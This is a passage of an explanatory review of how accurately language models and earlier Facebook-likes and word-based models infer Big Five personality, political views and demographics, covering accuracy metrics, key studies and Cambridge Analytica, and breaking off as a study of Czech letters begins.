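# How accurately language models infer personality, politics and demographics from ordinary dialogue

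## Personality traits and how the accuracy of an inference is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can estimate a person's personality, political leaning or demographic details from what they write or say. Earlier, researchers made such predictions from Facebook likes and posts, using statistical models trained for each trait. A language model needs only some ordinary text and an instruction.

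Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, ran a typical test. Each of 566 Americans sent 15 messages to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, without knowing the purpose of the study. The researchers then gave GPT-4 the transcript and told it to rate the user on five personality traits, using whole numbers from 1 to 5. They did this three times and averaged the ratings. After the chat, each participant also filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire. Each person therefore had two sets of five scores, one from the model and one from the questionnaire, and the more closely the two sets match, the more accurate the inference is. How closely they can match depends on the questionnaire as well as the model.

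### The Big Five and its questionnaires

The five traits are the Big Five, the standard model of personality in psychology. Soto and John, in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, divide each into three narrower parts, which also serve as a working definition:

- Extraversion: sociability, assertiveness, energy.
- Agreeableness: compassion, respectfulness, trust.
- Conscientiousness: organisation, productiveness, responsibility.
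- Neuroticism: anxiety, depression, emotional volatility. Soto and John prefer the name "negative emotionality", because "neurotic" still sounds like a diagnosis.
- Openness: intellectual curiosity, aesthetic sensitivity, creative imagination. It concerns a person's mental life, though laypeople often take the word to mean sociable.

Each of the five traits is a scale rather than a type. Everyone has a score on each, most people score somewhere in the middle, and the five scores are only loosely related. The hope of inferring these scores from text rests on an old idea called the lexical hypothesis, which holds that everyday language encodes the differences between people that matter. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) starts from this hypothesis in its study of 518 interview transcripts.

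The GPT-4 experiment used the BFI-2, a questionnaire with 60 short phrases, twelve for each trait. People rate their agreement with each phrase from 1 to 5. Half the phrases describe the high end of a trait and half the low end, so agreeing with every phrase does not produce a high score. Soto and John report two kinds of reliability, meaning how consistent a measure's results are. Cronbach's alpha, which reflects how strongly the items of one scale correlate with each other, averaged 0.87 across the five traits. When 110 students retook the test eight weeks later, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.80 on average.

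Many studies do not have ten minutes per participant for a personality questionnaire. Rammstedt and John (2007), in *Measuring personality in one minute or less*, offered the BFI-10, which shortens the original 44-item inventory to two items per trait. *Teacher Personality Predicts Emotional Well-Being and Academic Achievement in Students* cites correlations of 0.74 to 0.89 between BFI-10 scores and those from the 44 items. The BFI-10's internal consistency, measured by Cronbach's alpha, is lower. Zhu and colleagues found alphas from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness. *Big Five Personality Traits Predict Successful Transitions From School to Vocational Education*, which found internal consistencies as low as 0.35, attributes the low values partly to the choice of two items that cover different sides of each trait. It also cites a higher average, 0.75, for agreement between scores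 from one occasion to the next.

A third source of questionnaires is the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain bank of more than 3,000 items. Researchers have built over 250 scales from it, including a 50-item measure of the Big Five. A "Big Five score" can therefore be based on anywhere from two to a dozen items per trait.

### Traits and states

A trait is how someone tends to think, feel and behave over long periods and in many situations. A state is how they think, feel and behave over a shorter period, so a reserved person can be in a talkative state for an evening. Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026), in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, cite earlier work in which differences between people accounted for only 18 to 33% of the variance in momentary Big Five states. The rest was variation within the same person from one moment to another. Extraversion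 varies the most, while agreeableness is comparatively steady.

This makes it harder to infer a trait from one conversation. Given those percentages, even an error-free reading of a person's state at a single moment would correlate with their long-run average at only about 0.42 to 0.57, the square roots of 0.18 and 0.33. Inferences from a conversation could do better, because people also talk about their jobs, their habits and their past. Still, a good guess about someone's mood can look like a mediocre guess about their character, so the stability of model estimates over time needs separate evidence.

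### What self-report captures and what it misses

Most studies in this area measure accuracy by comparing an inference with self-report, the person's own answers to a questionnaire. Those answers draw on a lifetime of observation, including thoughts and feelings that nobody else can see. But they also reflect the person's self-image, which can be wrong.

General vanity seems to distort self-ratings less than one might expect. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis covering 33,033 people, generally found no difference between average self-ratings and average ratings by informants, people who know the person. *Self- and Observer Reports of Personality* (Ashton and Lee, 2025) likewise describes the averages as comparable when the observer is a spouse, relative or close friend, though openness is something of an exception. But even when the averages are equal, the two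 ratings can still differ greatly for individuals, and the self-rating is not always the correct one. In the research behind *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, psychologists unobtrusively recorded how often people did various things over four days. Close acquaintances predicted this behaviour as accurately as the people themselves did, and each set of ratings often contained information the other lacked.

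*An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010), a set of meta-analyses covering 44,178 people, found that ratings by others predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did. This is why it matters that a model's output is, as Zhu and colleagues insist, a prediction of self-reported scores and not a measurement of personality itself. A model could get the questionnaire score wrong but still correctly infer something about how the person behaves, and a comparison with self-report alone would count that as an error.

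Ratings by other people also provide a benchmark. The figures below, from Connelly and Ones, are correlations between a person's self-rating and one other person's rating of them. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Trait | Family member | Friend | Work colleague | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
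| Openness | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Neuroticism | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Agreeableness | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Connelly and Ones attribute this pattern to intimacy, which matters most for traits that are hard to see from outside, such as neuroticism. Time spent together does not explain it. Colleagues see each other constantly but do only a little better than strangers on most traits. Parents have usually known the person longest, yet they reach 0.28 to 0.36, compared with 0.40 to 0.50 for spouses.

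Correlations in individual samples can be higher or lower. Soto and John found self–peer correlations from 0.42 for openness to 0.69 for extraversion among 184 people. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* compares Czech, Estonian, Flemish and German samples on 30 narrower traits and reports average correlations between 0.32 and 0.47. A correlation of 0.4 between informant ratings and self-ratings is ordinary.

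It is debatable which column is the fair comparison for a language model. The model has never met the person, which suggests the last column, for strangers. But the model also has only words to go on, and human strangers judge poorly from words alone. In the few samples where strangers judged people only from text or electronic messages, Connelly and Ones found that agreement between two judges was just 0.09 to 0.23, the lowest for any kind of information. Beating strangers is therefore a modest achievement compared with matching a friend from a few pages of text, which would be considerable.

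### Correlation, error and classification scores

The usual measure of accuracy for personality is Pearson's correlation, r. For inferred scores x and self-reported scores y, with means x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The numerator grows when people whom the model scores above its average also rate themselves above the average self-rating. Only relative position affects r, so adding a constant to all the scores, or multiplying them by a positive constant, does not change it.

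In the GPT-4 experiment this made a practical difference. The inferred scores were too low on every trait, by about 0.4 points for openness and about 1.6 for neuroticism on a scale that runs only from 1 to 5. None of that shows in r. It does show in the mean absolute error, the average distance between the inferred and the self-reported score:

mean absolute error = (1/n) × Σ|x − y|

where n is the number of people. This measure has its own trap, because a model can earn a small error by knowing nothing and staying near the middle. Zhu and colleagues treat an error of 0.5 or less as high precision. In their sample, self-reported openness had a standard deviation of only 0.63. If the scores were roughly normal, assigning the sample mean to all 518 people would produce an error of about 0.50, right at the threshold, with no information about anyone. For conscientiousness, whose standard deviation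 was 1.30, the same trick would give an error of about 1.04.

The trait a model infers best can depend on whether accuracy is measured by error or by correlation. When Zhu and colleagues prompted GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, its error was lowest for openness, at below 0.7, but the correlation for that trait was −0.03. Its highest correlation, 0.16 for conscientiousness, came with an error above 1.4.

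Other studies treat the problem as sorting people into classes, such as high or low extraversion, or the political left and right. Three scores are common.

*Accuracy* is the share of people whom the model puts in the correct class. It depends heavily on how common each class is. If 90 of 100 people belong to one party, assigning everybody to that party gives an accuracy of 90%.

*Macro F1* penalises this. Precision is the share of the model's assignments to a class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's members that the model finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all classes, so small classes count as much as large ones. In the example, F1 is 0.95 for the large party and 0 for the small one, so macro F1 is about 0.47.

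*AUC* is the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. Calculating it requires a score for each person, not just a label, but no cut-off. Like r, it depends on how people are ordered.

Correlation, AUC and accuracy can't be converted into one another without assumptions about how the scores are distributed. Guessing yields a correlation of 0, an AUC of 0.5, and an accuracy that depends on the mix of classes. Splitting a continuous trait at the median also discards information, since someone just above the median counts the same as someone at the top of the scale. If a researcher drops the people in the middle and tests only on the extremes, accuracy rises even though the model has not improved.

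Small samples also make accuracy estimates imprecise. With 100 people, an observed r of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.11 to 0.47, so small differences between traits or models in studies of that size are very weak evidence of real differences.

### What a correlation means for one person

A correlation describes a group. To see what it implies for an individual, assume that inferred and self-reported scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve, and ask how often the model puts someone on the correct side of the average. The answer is

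P(correct side) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. There is a geometric way to see why. After rescaling, one can draw each person as a point in a round cloud, with the two scores as positions along two directions. The angle between the directions is θ, where cos θ = r. One line through the centre separates people above and below average on the first score, and another does the same for the second. The two lines also cross at the angle θ, and the scores disagree only for people in the two wedges between them, which make up θ/π of the cloud. Subtracting that share from 1 gives the formula.

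In the human benchmarks, a stranger's rating of openness correlates with self-report at 0.12, a friend's rating of agreeableness at 0.29, and a spouse's rating of openness at 0.44. The last column below shows the AUC these ratings would have under the same normality assumption if people were split at the average of their self-reports, calculated as 1/2 + (2/π) × arcsin(r/√2).

| r | Correct side of the average | AUC |
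|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 54% | 0.55 |
| 0.29 | 59% | 0.63 |
| 0.44 | 65% | 0.70 |

Random guessing would put 50% of people on the correct side. Zhu and colleagues describe an r between 0.3 and 0.5 as moderate agreement, which here means 60 to 67% of people on the correct side. Readers can easily mistake an r of 0.44, 65% on the correct side and an AUC of 0.70 for three levels of performance, but all three describe the same set of ratings.

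An estimate is more likely to place someone on the correct side of the average when their self-report is further from it. At r = 0.44, the chance is 69% for someone whose self-report is one standard deviation above average and 84% for someone two standard deviations above. For the many people near the average, it is close to 50%. Knowing the estimate multiplies the standard deviation of the likely self-report by √(1 − r²), which at r = 0.44 reduces it by only 10%.

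For inferred scores, "average" must mean the average of the model's own estimates. GPT-4 rated people so far below their self-reports on neuroticism that using the questionnaire's average as the cut-off for both sets of scores would wrongly class many of them as below average. Someone who has only one estimate from the model cannot make this adjustment.

### Unreliable measures and lower correlations

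Noise in either set of scores pulls the correlation towards zero. The attenuation formula says by how much:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the inferred scores × reliability of the questionnaire)

"True r" is the correlation that error-free versions of both measures would have. Suppose it is 0.50 and the model's scores have a reliability of 0.90. Against the BFI-2, with its average alpha of 0.87, the expected correlation is 0.50 × √(0.90 × 0.87), or about 0.44. Against the two openness items of the BFI-10, with the alpha of 0.43 that Zhu and colleagues found, the expected correlation for the same model is about 0.31. With that alpha, even a flawless inference of openness could not correlate above 0.66 with the questionnaire scores.

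The size of the correction depends on which measure of reliability goes into the formula. Alpha probably understates the BFI-10's reliability, for the reason already given. Using the retest figure of 0.75 instead raises the expected result in the example from 0.31 to 0.41.

Connelly and Ones report raw correlations between self-ratings and observers' ratings of 0.29 to 0.41 across all kinds of acquaintance. Correcting for the unreliability of self-ratings and for disagreement between observers raises the range to 0.71 to 0.82. The corrected figures estimate how well self-ratings would match everything that observers as a group could know, which is far more than any single friend knows. A model's raw correlation should therefore be compared with the raw human figures.

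### Estimates with and without training

Researchers obtain model estimates in two main ways. In zero-shot inference, which the GPT-4 experiment used, they instruct the model to rate a person from the text, without giving it worked examples or training it for the task. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on labelled examples, here texts paired with their writers' questionnaire scores. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, another small OpenAI model, on 80% of their participants and tested it on the other 20%. Testing on different people is essential because a model can memorise the ones it was trained on.

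Absolute error also tests fine-tuned and zero-shot models differently. A fine-tuned model is trained on questionnaire scores from the same sample, including their average and spread. A zero-shot model has to estimate what a given score, such as a 3, represents without those examples.

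## Predictions from Facebook likes and posts before language models

Researchers had to train the statistical models that preceded large language models on data from thousands of people who had already taken a personality questionnaire. Most of these people came from myPersonality, a Facebook application that about 4.5 million users installed between 2007 and 2012 to take psychological tests. Many users also agreed to share their profiles for research. The accuracy figures from this work apply to Facebook as it was in those years.

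### From a table of likes to a prediction

The best-known study is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013). It used Facebook likes from 58,466 American volunteers from myPersonality, which Stillwell owned. A like is a click that marks approval of a page, such as one for a band, a brand, a politician or a joke. Their method had four steps.

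1. *Build a table.* Each row is a user and each column is one of 55,814 likes. A cell contains 1 if the user clicked that like and 0 if not. The table had about 10 million ones among 3.3 billion cells, so it was 99.7% zeros.
2. *Shrink it.* A regression on 55,814 mostly empty columns would largely fit noise. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, which approximates the table M as a product of three smaller ones, M ≈ UΣVᵀ. Each column of V is a weighted pattern of likes that tend to occur together, and each row of U places one user on those patterns. They kept the 100 strongest patterns, or components, so 100 numbers now stood for each person's likes.
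3. *Fit a regression.* For a trait such as openness, the model is: predicted score = a + b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + … + b₁₀₀c₁₀₀. The c's are the user's component scores, and the computer chooses a and the b's to match the questionnaire scores as closely as possible. For attributes with two classes, such as party, logistic regression turns a similar sum into a probability.
4. *Test on other people.* The researchers split the users into ten groups, trained on nine and predicted the tenth, then rotated until every group had served as the test.

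This procedure can use likes that have no obvious connection with the trait. Liking "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of a high intelligence score, despite having no obvious connection with intelligence. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay group, so the model had to rely on weaker but more popular signals, such as liking "Britney Spears". Avoiding obviously revealing pages would therefore have given these users little protection.

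### How accurate the predictions from likes were

Kosinski and colleagues could separate some groups very well, with an AUC of 0.95 for African Americans versus Caucasian Americans, 0.93 for men versus women, and 0.85 for Democrats versus Republicans. The AUC was 0.82 for Christians versus Muslims, and between 0.65 and 0.73 for relationship status and alcohol, cigarette or drug use. It was lowest, at 0.60, for whether a user's parents had stayed together until the user was 21.

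The paper's abstract describes these figures as the share of "cases" the model gets right, which is easy to misread. An AUC is the share of pairs, with one person drawn from each group, that the model ranks correctly. For gay and heterosexual men the AUC was 0.88, but only 4.3% of the men in the sample counted as gay. If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, and the cut-off is set to catch half of the gay men, about two thirds of the men above it would be heterosexual.

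The labels also had limits. Party and religion came from what users chose to put on their profiles, and only 9,752 people supplied usable political views. People who announce their politics may well be easier to classify than others. The researchers labeled ethnicity by inspecting profile pictures.

Personality was harder to predict. The correlation with self-report was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and about 0.30 for the other three traits. The correlation was 0.75 for age, 0.39 for intelligence, and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. Kosinski and colleagues suggest that the correlation for satisfaction was low because mood swings affect people's answers, while likes accumulate over a longer period.

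They also made a bolder claim, that likes are roughly as informative about openness as the personality test itself. They based this on 0.43 being close to 0.50, the correlation between two sittings of the openness questionnaire. But the two figures are close partly because the questionnaire was unreliable. A retest correlation of 0.50 is poor, and the test had only 20 items for all five traits. By the attenuation formula, an error-free inference of openness could have correlated with such a questionnaire at up to 0.71, the square root of 0.50.

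Predictions became more accurate with more likes, but each additional like helped less. The researchers took 500 users with at least 300 likes each and repeated the predictions using random subsets of each user's likes. Predictions from even one random like were more accurate than guessing.

### The comparison with friends and spouses

Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) put the method against human judges, in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*. Their volunteers had taken a 100-item questionnaire, and Facebook friends had rated many of them on a ten-item version. The researchers also used the meta-analysis by Connelly and Ones as a benchmark for different kinds of acquaintance. According to the University of Cambridge, the computer needed this many likes to beat each judge:

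| Human judge | Likes needed |
|---|---|
| Work colleague | 10 |
| Friend or cohabitant | 70 |
| Parent or sibling | 150 |
| Spouse | 300 |

The average user had about 227 likes, enough for the model to be more accurate than a sibling but not a spouse. A few people who like thousands of pages raise that average. The median in the 2013 sample was 68, so for about half of those users the model would not have had enough likes to be more accurate than a friend.

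In the paper's main result, the computer's judgments had a correlation of 0.56 with self-reports, and the friends' judgments had a correlation of 0.49. A reviewer writing for Hogan Assessments objected to the popular conclusion that computers judge personality better than people do, partly because this gap is small. Hogan sells personality tests and so has a commercial interest in questionnaires, but the reviewer is right about the gap. Under the normality assumption used earlier, a correlation of 0.56 puts 69% of people on the correct side of the average, and 0.49 puts 66% there.

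It is also somewhat unclear which numbers to compare. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining* (Marengo and Montag, 2020) lists correlations from the same paper that range from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.51 for openness, with an average of 0.43. The 0.56 therefore probably includes a correction for unreliable measures. The raw correlations that Connelly and Ones report average 0.35 for a friend and 0.43 for a family member. Using these lower figures, the computer is still more accurate than a friend but only as accurate as a family member.

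The comparison also favours the computer because the regression learned to predict self-reports from thousands of examples, whereas a friend filling in ten items has had no such training. The result shows that likes predict questionnaire answers well, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's title.

### Words instead of likes

Facebook posts are closer than likes to the text that language models now work with. Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, analysed 15.4 million status updates by about 75,000 myPersonality volunteers. Each volunteer had written at least 1,000 words, and the average was 4,129.

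Psychologists had usually counted words in categories chosen in advance, most often with a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). Its 64 categories include articles, family and anger. Schwartz and colleagues instead counted every word and every two- or three-word phrase that at least 1% of users had written, a total of 24,530. They also used 2,000 topics, which are clusters of words that tend to appear in the same messages. An algorithm found the topics without information about who had written what. The researchers then trained regressions on three quarters of the users and tested them on the rest.

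The open vocabulary predicted every trait better than the fixed categories. Correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.42, compared with 0.21 to 0.29 for LIWC, and adding the LIWC categories to the full set of words and topics did not raise them. The correlation for age was 0.84. The model correctly classified 91.9% of users as male or female, compared with 62% if it had called everyone female.

Many of the words associated with personality traits are unsurprising. Extraverts wrote "party" and "love you", introverts wrote "computer" and "reading", and people high in neuroticism wrote "sick of", a more informative phrase than "sick" alone. Other associations were new, such as those between introversion and Japanese comics, and between emotional stability and talk of sports and holidays.

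Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*, examined whether personality predictions from Facebook posts work like a personality test. They trained a model on 66,732 users and tested it on 4,824 others. The correlation between its predictions and self-reports averaged 0.38. It was 0.34 for people who had taken a 20-item questionnaire and 0.41 for those who had taken a 100-item one, about what one would expect if noise in the shorter questionnaire hid some of the model's accuracy.

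The table gives the correlation with self-report for each trait in the four studies. The figures for Youyou and colleagues come from Marengo and Montag.

| Trait | Likes: Kosinski and colleagues | Likes: Youyou and colleagues | Words: Schwartz and colleagues | Words: Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
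| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Neuroticism | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

For 745 people, Park and colleagues also had ratings from a friend. The model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.39 with self-report, compared with 0.32 for the friends' ratings, a difference that could be due to chance. The friends rated each trait with only two items, which probably lowered their correlation. Averaging the model's estimate with the friend's rating raised the correlation to 0.45, so each contained information the other lacked.

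Its estimates were also fairly steady over time. When the researchers scored the same people from their posts in two consecutive six-month periods, the estimates correlated at 0.70 on average. With a year between the two periods, the correlation was 0.61.

The model was worse than the questionnaires at telling one trait from another. Conscientiousness and agreeableness correlated at 0.17 in the questionnaires but at 0.44 in the model's estimates. Park and colleagues point to shared vocabulary, since people high in either trait write "great" and "wonderful" more and swear less, so the model also rates agreeable writers as more conscientious. The estimates barely tracked some narrower parts of the traits. Among the 348 people who took a much longer questionnaire, the conscientiousness estimate correlated with cautiousness at only 0.08.

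### What the pooled results support

Three meta-analyses found typical correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between predicted and measured personality traits. Azucar, Marengo and Settanni (2018), in *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media*, found averages from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Marengo and Montag found an average of 0.34 across 23 Facebook studies. The most recent, *Digital data and personality* (2024), found an average of 0.30 across 42 studies of computer prediction from many kinds of digital data. The first two meta-analyses also found that accuracy improves when a model combines several kinds of data or adds demographic details.

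*Digital data and personality* also pools 30 samples in which people did the judging, with averages from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness. In this meta-analysis people did better than computers, the reverse of what Youyou and colleagues reported. The comparison is indirect, because the human and computer results come from different people and different information. Still, it is a reason not to treat "computers beat humans" as a general finding. Youyou and colleagues showed it for one kind of data, and only for users with enough likes.

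The agreement between the meta-analyses is also weaker evidence than it seems, because 17 of the 23 studies that Marengo and Montag pooled used myPersonality data. They adjusted for this overlap statistically, but no such adjustment can correct for the absence of people who never installed the application. In the 2013 likes study, the average age was 25.6 and 62% of users were female. The word studies also excluded anyone who had posted fewer than 1,000 words. Park and colleagues warn that their model may not work on text from outside Facebook, or even on Facebook text other than status updates.

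Results in Marengo and Montag's list range from −0.35 to 0.77. Both extremes come from studies that had at most a few hundred participants and did not test their models on new users. Results from the large studies that did run this test vary much less and deserve most of the weight.

Each new trait also required new labels. Park and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each of five traits, and adding a sixth would have required thousands of users who had taken a test for it. Scarce labels also meant cruder models. Kosinski and colleagues had data on parental separation for only 766 users, so they used 30 components instead of 100 to predict it. With enough labels, the method could also predict attributes other than personality. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, trained models on the likes and posts of 2,623 Americans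 and predicted income with a correlation of up to 0.43. Zero-shot language models have since removed the need for labels, including for Facebook posts.

Models based on likes also become outdated. "The Colbert Report" was one of the best predictors of high intelligence in 2013, but the programme ended the following year. A model can't use likes for pages created after it was trained, and the kind of people who like an older page can change over time. The model therefore needs regular retraining on people who have taken the questionnaire recently. Words probably remain useful predictors for longer than likes, though slang also changes.

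Marengo and Montag conclude that predictions from Facebook data are too inaccurate for assessing individuals but may be useful for groups. For example, likes predict extraversion with a correlation of 0.40. If an advertiser picks the tenth of users with the highest predicted extraversion, and predicted and self-reported scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, this group's average self-report is 0.7 standard deviations above the general average. That may be worthwhile if the advertiser is buying a million views. Yet more than one in five people in the group would rate themselves as less extraverted than average. Targeting them would waste a little of the advertiser's money, but an employer or insurer using the same scores would misjudge each of them. *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* (2025), a review of the field, lists both kinds of use, from personalised marketing to detecting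 mental health problems.

### Cambridge Analytica

This research became famous in 2018 because of Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked on American election campaigns. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, had collected the firm's Facebook data in 2014 through his own application, not through myPersonality.

The procedure, which the US Federal Trade Commission described in a 2019 complaint, closely resembles the one above. The application collected likes from the 250,000 to 270,000 Americans who answered its personality questionnaire, then data from 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends, who had never used it. Kogan trained a model on the people with questionnaire scores, applied it to the friends, and matched the results to American voter records for Cambridge Analytica. The commission ruled later that year that Cambridge Analytica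 had deceived users, because the application had told them it would not collect their names or other identifying information.

After seizing the company's servers, the UK Information Commissioner reported to Parliament in October 2020 that the models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. In internal messages, some of the company's staff doubted the predictions. The commissioner also found no evidence that the company had worked on the Brexit referendum, beyond some initial enquiries.

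The two regulators established that the company obtained personal data by deception and had personality scores made for millions of voters, but not that the scores were accurate or that using them changed anyone's vote. Experiments that match ads to people's personality traits can test whether such targeting influences them, but neither regulator ran one.

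## Scoring posts, essays and diaries without training

*Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (Peters and Matz, 2024) was an early test of zero-shot scoring on the kind of Facebook data used to train the older models.

The researchers drew 1,000 adults at random from the myPersonality users who had completed a 100-item questionnaire and posted at least 200 status updates. They split each person's latest 200 updates, about 3,400 words, into batches of 20 because the models of the time could process only a limited amount of text at once. They gave each batch to the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a prompt that began "Rate the text on the Big Five personality dimensions". The prompt told the model to consider how personality might show in what people post online and to return only five numbers from 1 to 5.

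The researchers ran the ten batches three times, so a user's score on each trait was the mean of 30 ratings. They then correlated these means with the questionnaire scores, which the models had never received. This procedure has no weights to fit, so scoring a sixth trait would take one more word in the prompt, though checking its accuracy would still require a questionnaire.

### Facebook posts

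The average correlation with self-report was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4, or 0.29 overall. GPT-4 did better on all five traits, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Twenty updates, about 340 words, were enough to reach much of this accuracy, and most correlations were close to their maximum well before 200 updates.

Peters and Matz call this level of accuracy similar to that of trained models, citing an average correlation of 0.37 for the regression by Park and colleagues. The gap is wider among people who took a 100-item questionnaire, as everyone in the GPT sample had. For them, Park and colleagues reached 0.41. Training still helped, but it made little difference for any one person. Under the normality assumption used earlier, 63% of people would be placed on the correct side of the average at a correlation of 0.41, compared with 60% at GPT-4's 0.31.

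The paper's abstract also states that the inferences were more accurate for women and younger people on several traits, but for women this is true only of absolute error. Both models rated conscientiousness and agreeableness too low on average but rated women higher than men on both, so women's scores were closer to their self-reports. GPT-4 rated extraversion too high and again gave women higher scores, so its errors on that trait were larger for women. Correlations with self-report, calculated separately for men and women, did not differ significantly between the two. An employer who applied one cut-off to everybody would therefore misjudge men and women differently, while a researcher who ranked each sex separately would do about equally well with both. The evidence on age is weaker, because the differences appeared only with GPT-3.5, and its errors on agreeableness were smaller for older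 users.

For 68 of the users, a Facebook friend had also filled in a ten-item questionnaire about them. The friends' ratings correlated with self-report at 0.30 on average, almost the same as GPT-4's scores in the full sample. Peters and Matz conclude that ChatGPT is on a par with human observers, but with 68 people a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.50. For conscientiousness, the models' scores matched the friends' ratings more closely than either matched the users' self-reports. If this holds in larger samples, some of what is counted as error when the models are compared with self-report is agreement with how other people see the user.

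### Student essays and tweets

In *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* (2025), Piastra and Catellani applied a similar procedure to two public collections of text. One contains essays by psychology students, who wrote down whatever came into their heads for 20 minutes; 2,347 essays remained after cleaning. The other has up to 100 tweets from each of 294 people who had taken the BFI-10. The researchers prompted GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to act as a social psychologist and score each trait from −0.5 to +0.5. They ran the prompt four times and averaged the results.

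The table shows correlations with self-report from both studies.

| Trait | GPT-3.5, Facebook posts | GPT-4, Facebook posts | GPT-4o, essays | GPT-4o, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Extraversion | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Neuroticism | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

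The tweets gave much worse results than the essays. The short BFI-10 probably lowered all the correlations, but noise in the questionnaire cannot alone explain a correlation of −0.04 for openness. Piastra and Catellani also tried adding questionnaire items, lists of adjectives and descriptions of each trait's narrower parts to the instructions, but this hardly helped. The best addition raised the average for tweets from 0.13 to 0.16 and left the essays at 0.27. GPT-4o presumably needed no definition of the Big Five, since textbooks and papers about these traits are all over the internet.

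In another version of the prompt, Piastra and Catellani also asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 1 with every score. Higher confidence did not indicate better estimates. On the tweets, average confidence was highest for extraversion and openness, at about 0.80 and 0.79, the traits with the lowest correlations, 0.10 and −0.03. Neuroticism had the highest correlation, 0.27, and a confidence of 0.70. On the essays, the researchers discarded estimates below a minimum confidence, and the remaining estimates became less accurate as they raised that minimum.

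The higher GPT-4o rated a trait, the more confidence it reported. That confidence may reflect how visible the trait is in the text rather than how likely the estimate is to be right. When Piastra and Catellani reduced the number of tweets, the correlations fell towards zero, but the stated confidence stayed fairly high. A developer therefore can't use the stated confidence to decide whether a user has written enough for a profile.

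Agreement between repeated runs is also a poor guide to accuracy, because a model can make the same mistake every time. In the Facebook study, scores from different runs of the same model correlated at 0.73 to 0.96, but their correlations with self-report were around 0.3.

### A study that found almost nothing

Popa, Cola and colleagues (2025) were much more pessimistic in *How effective are Large Language Models (LLMs) at inferring people’s personality*, describing accuracy as close to random guessing. They tested GPT-4 and two models with downloadable weights, Mixtral and Llama 3, on the same student essays and on posts from 250 myPersonality users, with each person classed as high or low on each trait. The best average accuracy was 58% for the essays and 56% for the Facebook posts.

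For the essays, this is the same finding as Piastra and Catellani's, expressed in a different measure. With a correlation of 0.27, a model should place about 59% of people on the correct side of the average, which is almost exactly what Popa and colleagues observed.

The Facebook results conflict. Popa and colleagues report correlations mostly below 0.1, while Peters and Matz report 0.31 for GPT-4. Popa and colleagues had about 40 updates per user instead of 200, but Peters and Matz got much of their accuracy from 20. The smaller study's sample of 250 leaves room for chance, and the prompts were different, but neither seems enough to explain the whole gap. Peters and Matz's study deserves more weight because it had 1,000 people, but the conflict suggests that other models or other sets of posts may not produce correlations near 0.3.

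Popa and colleagues also compare their results with those of a trained model that reportedly reached 81% accuracy on both collections. Accuracy that high would require a correlation of about 0.82, which is roughly the correlation between two sittings of the BFI-2 and twice what Park and colleagues achieved. The 81% figure is hard to believe and is a poor standard for judging zero-shot scores.

### Flattering scores, and unflattering ones

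*Can ChatGPT read who you are?* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2024) compared the general level of GPT-3.5's scores with the self-ratings of 155 Czechs, a sample that matched the country's population in gender, age and education. Each participant wrote four letters of about 200 words for assigned scenarios: a job application, an invitation to join the writer on holiday, a complaint to the authorities about a problem at home, and an apology to someone close. The model rated each letter on one trait at a time, with instructions in Czech. Two trained human raters read the same letters.

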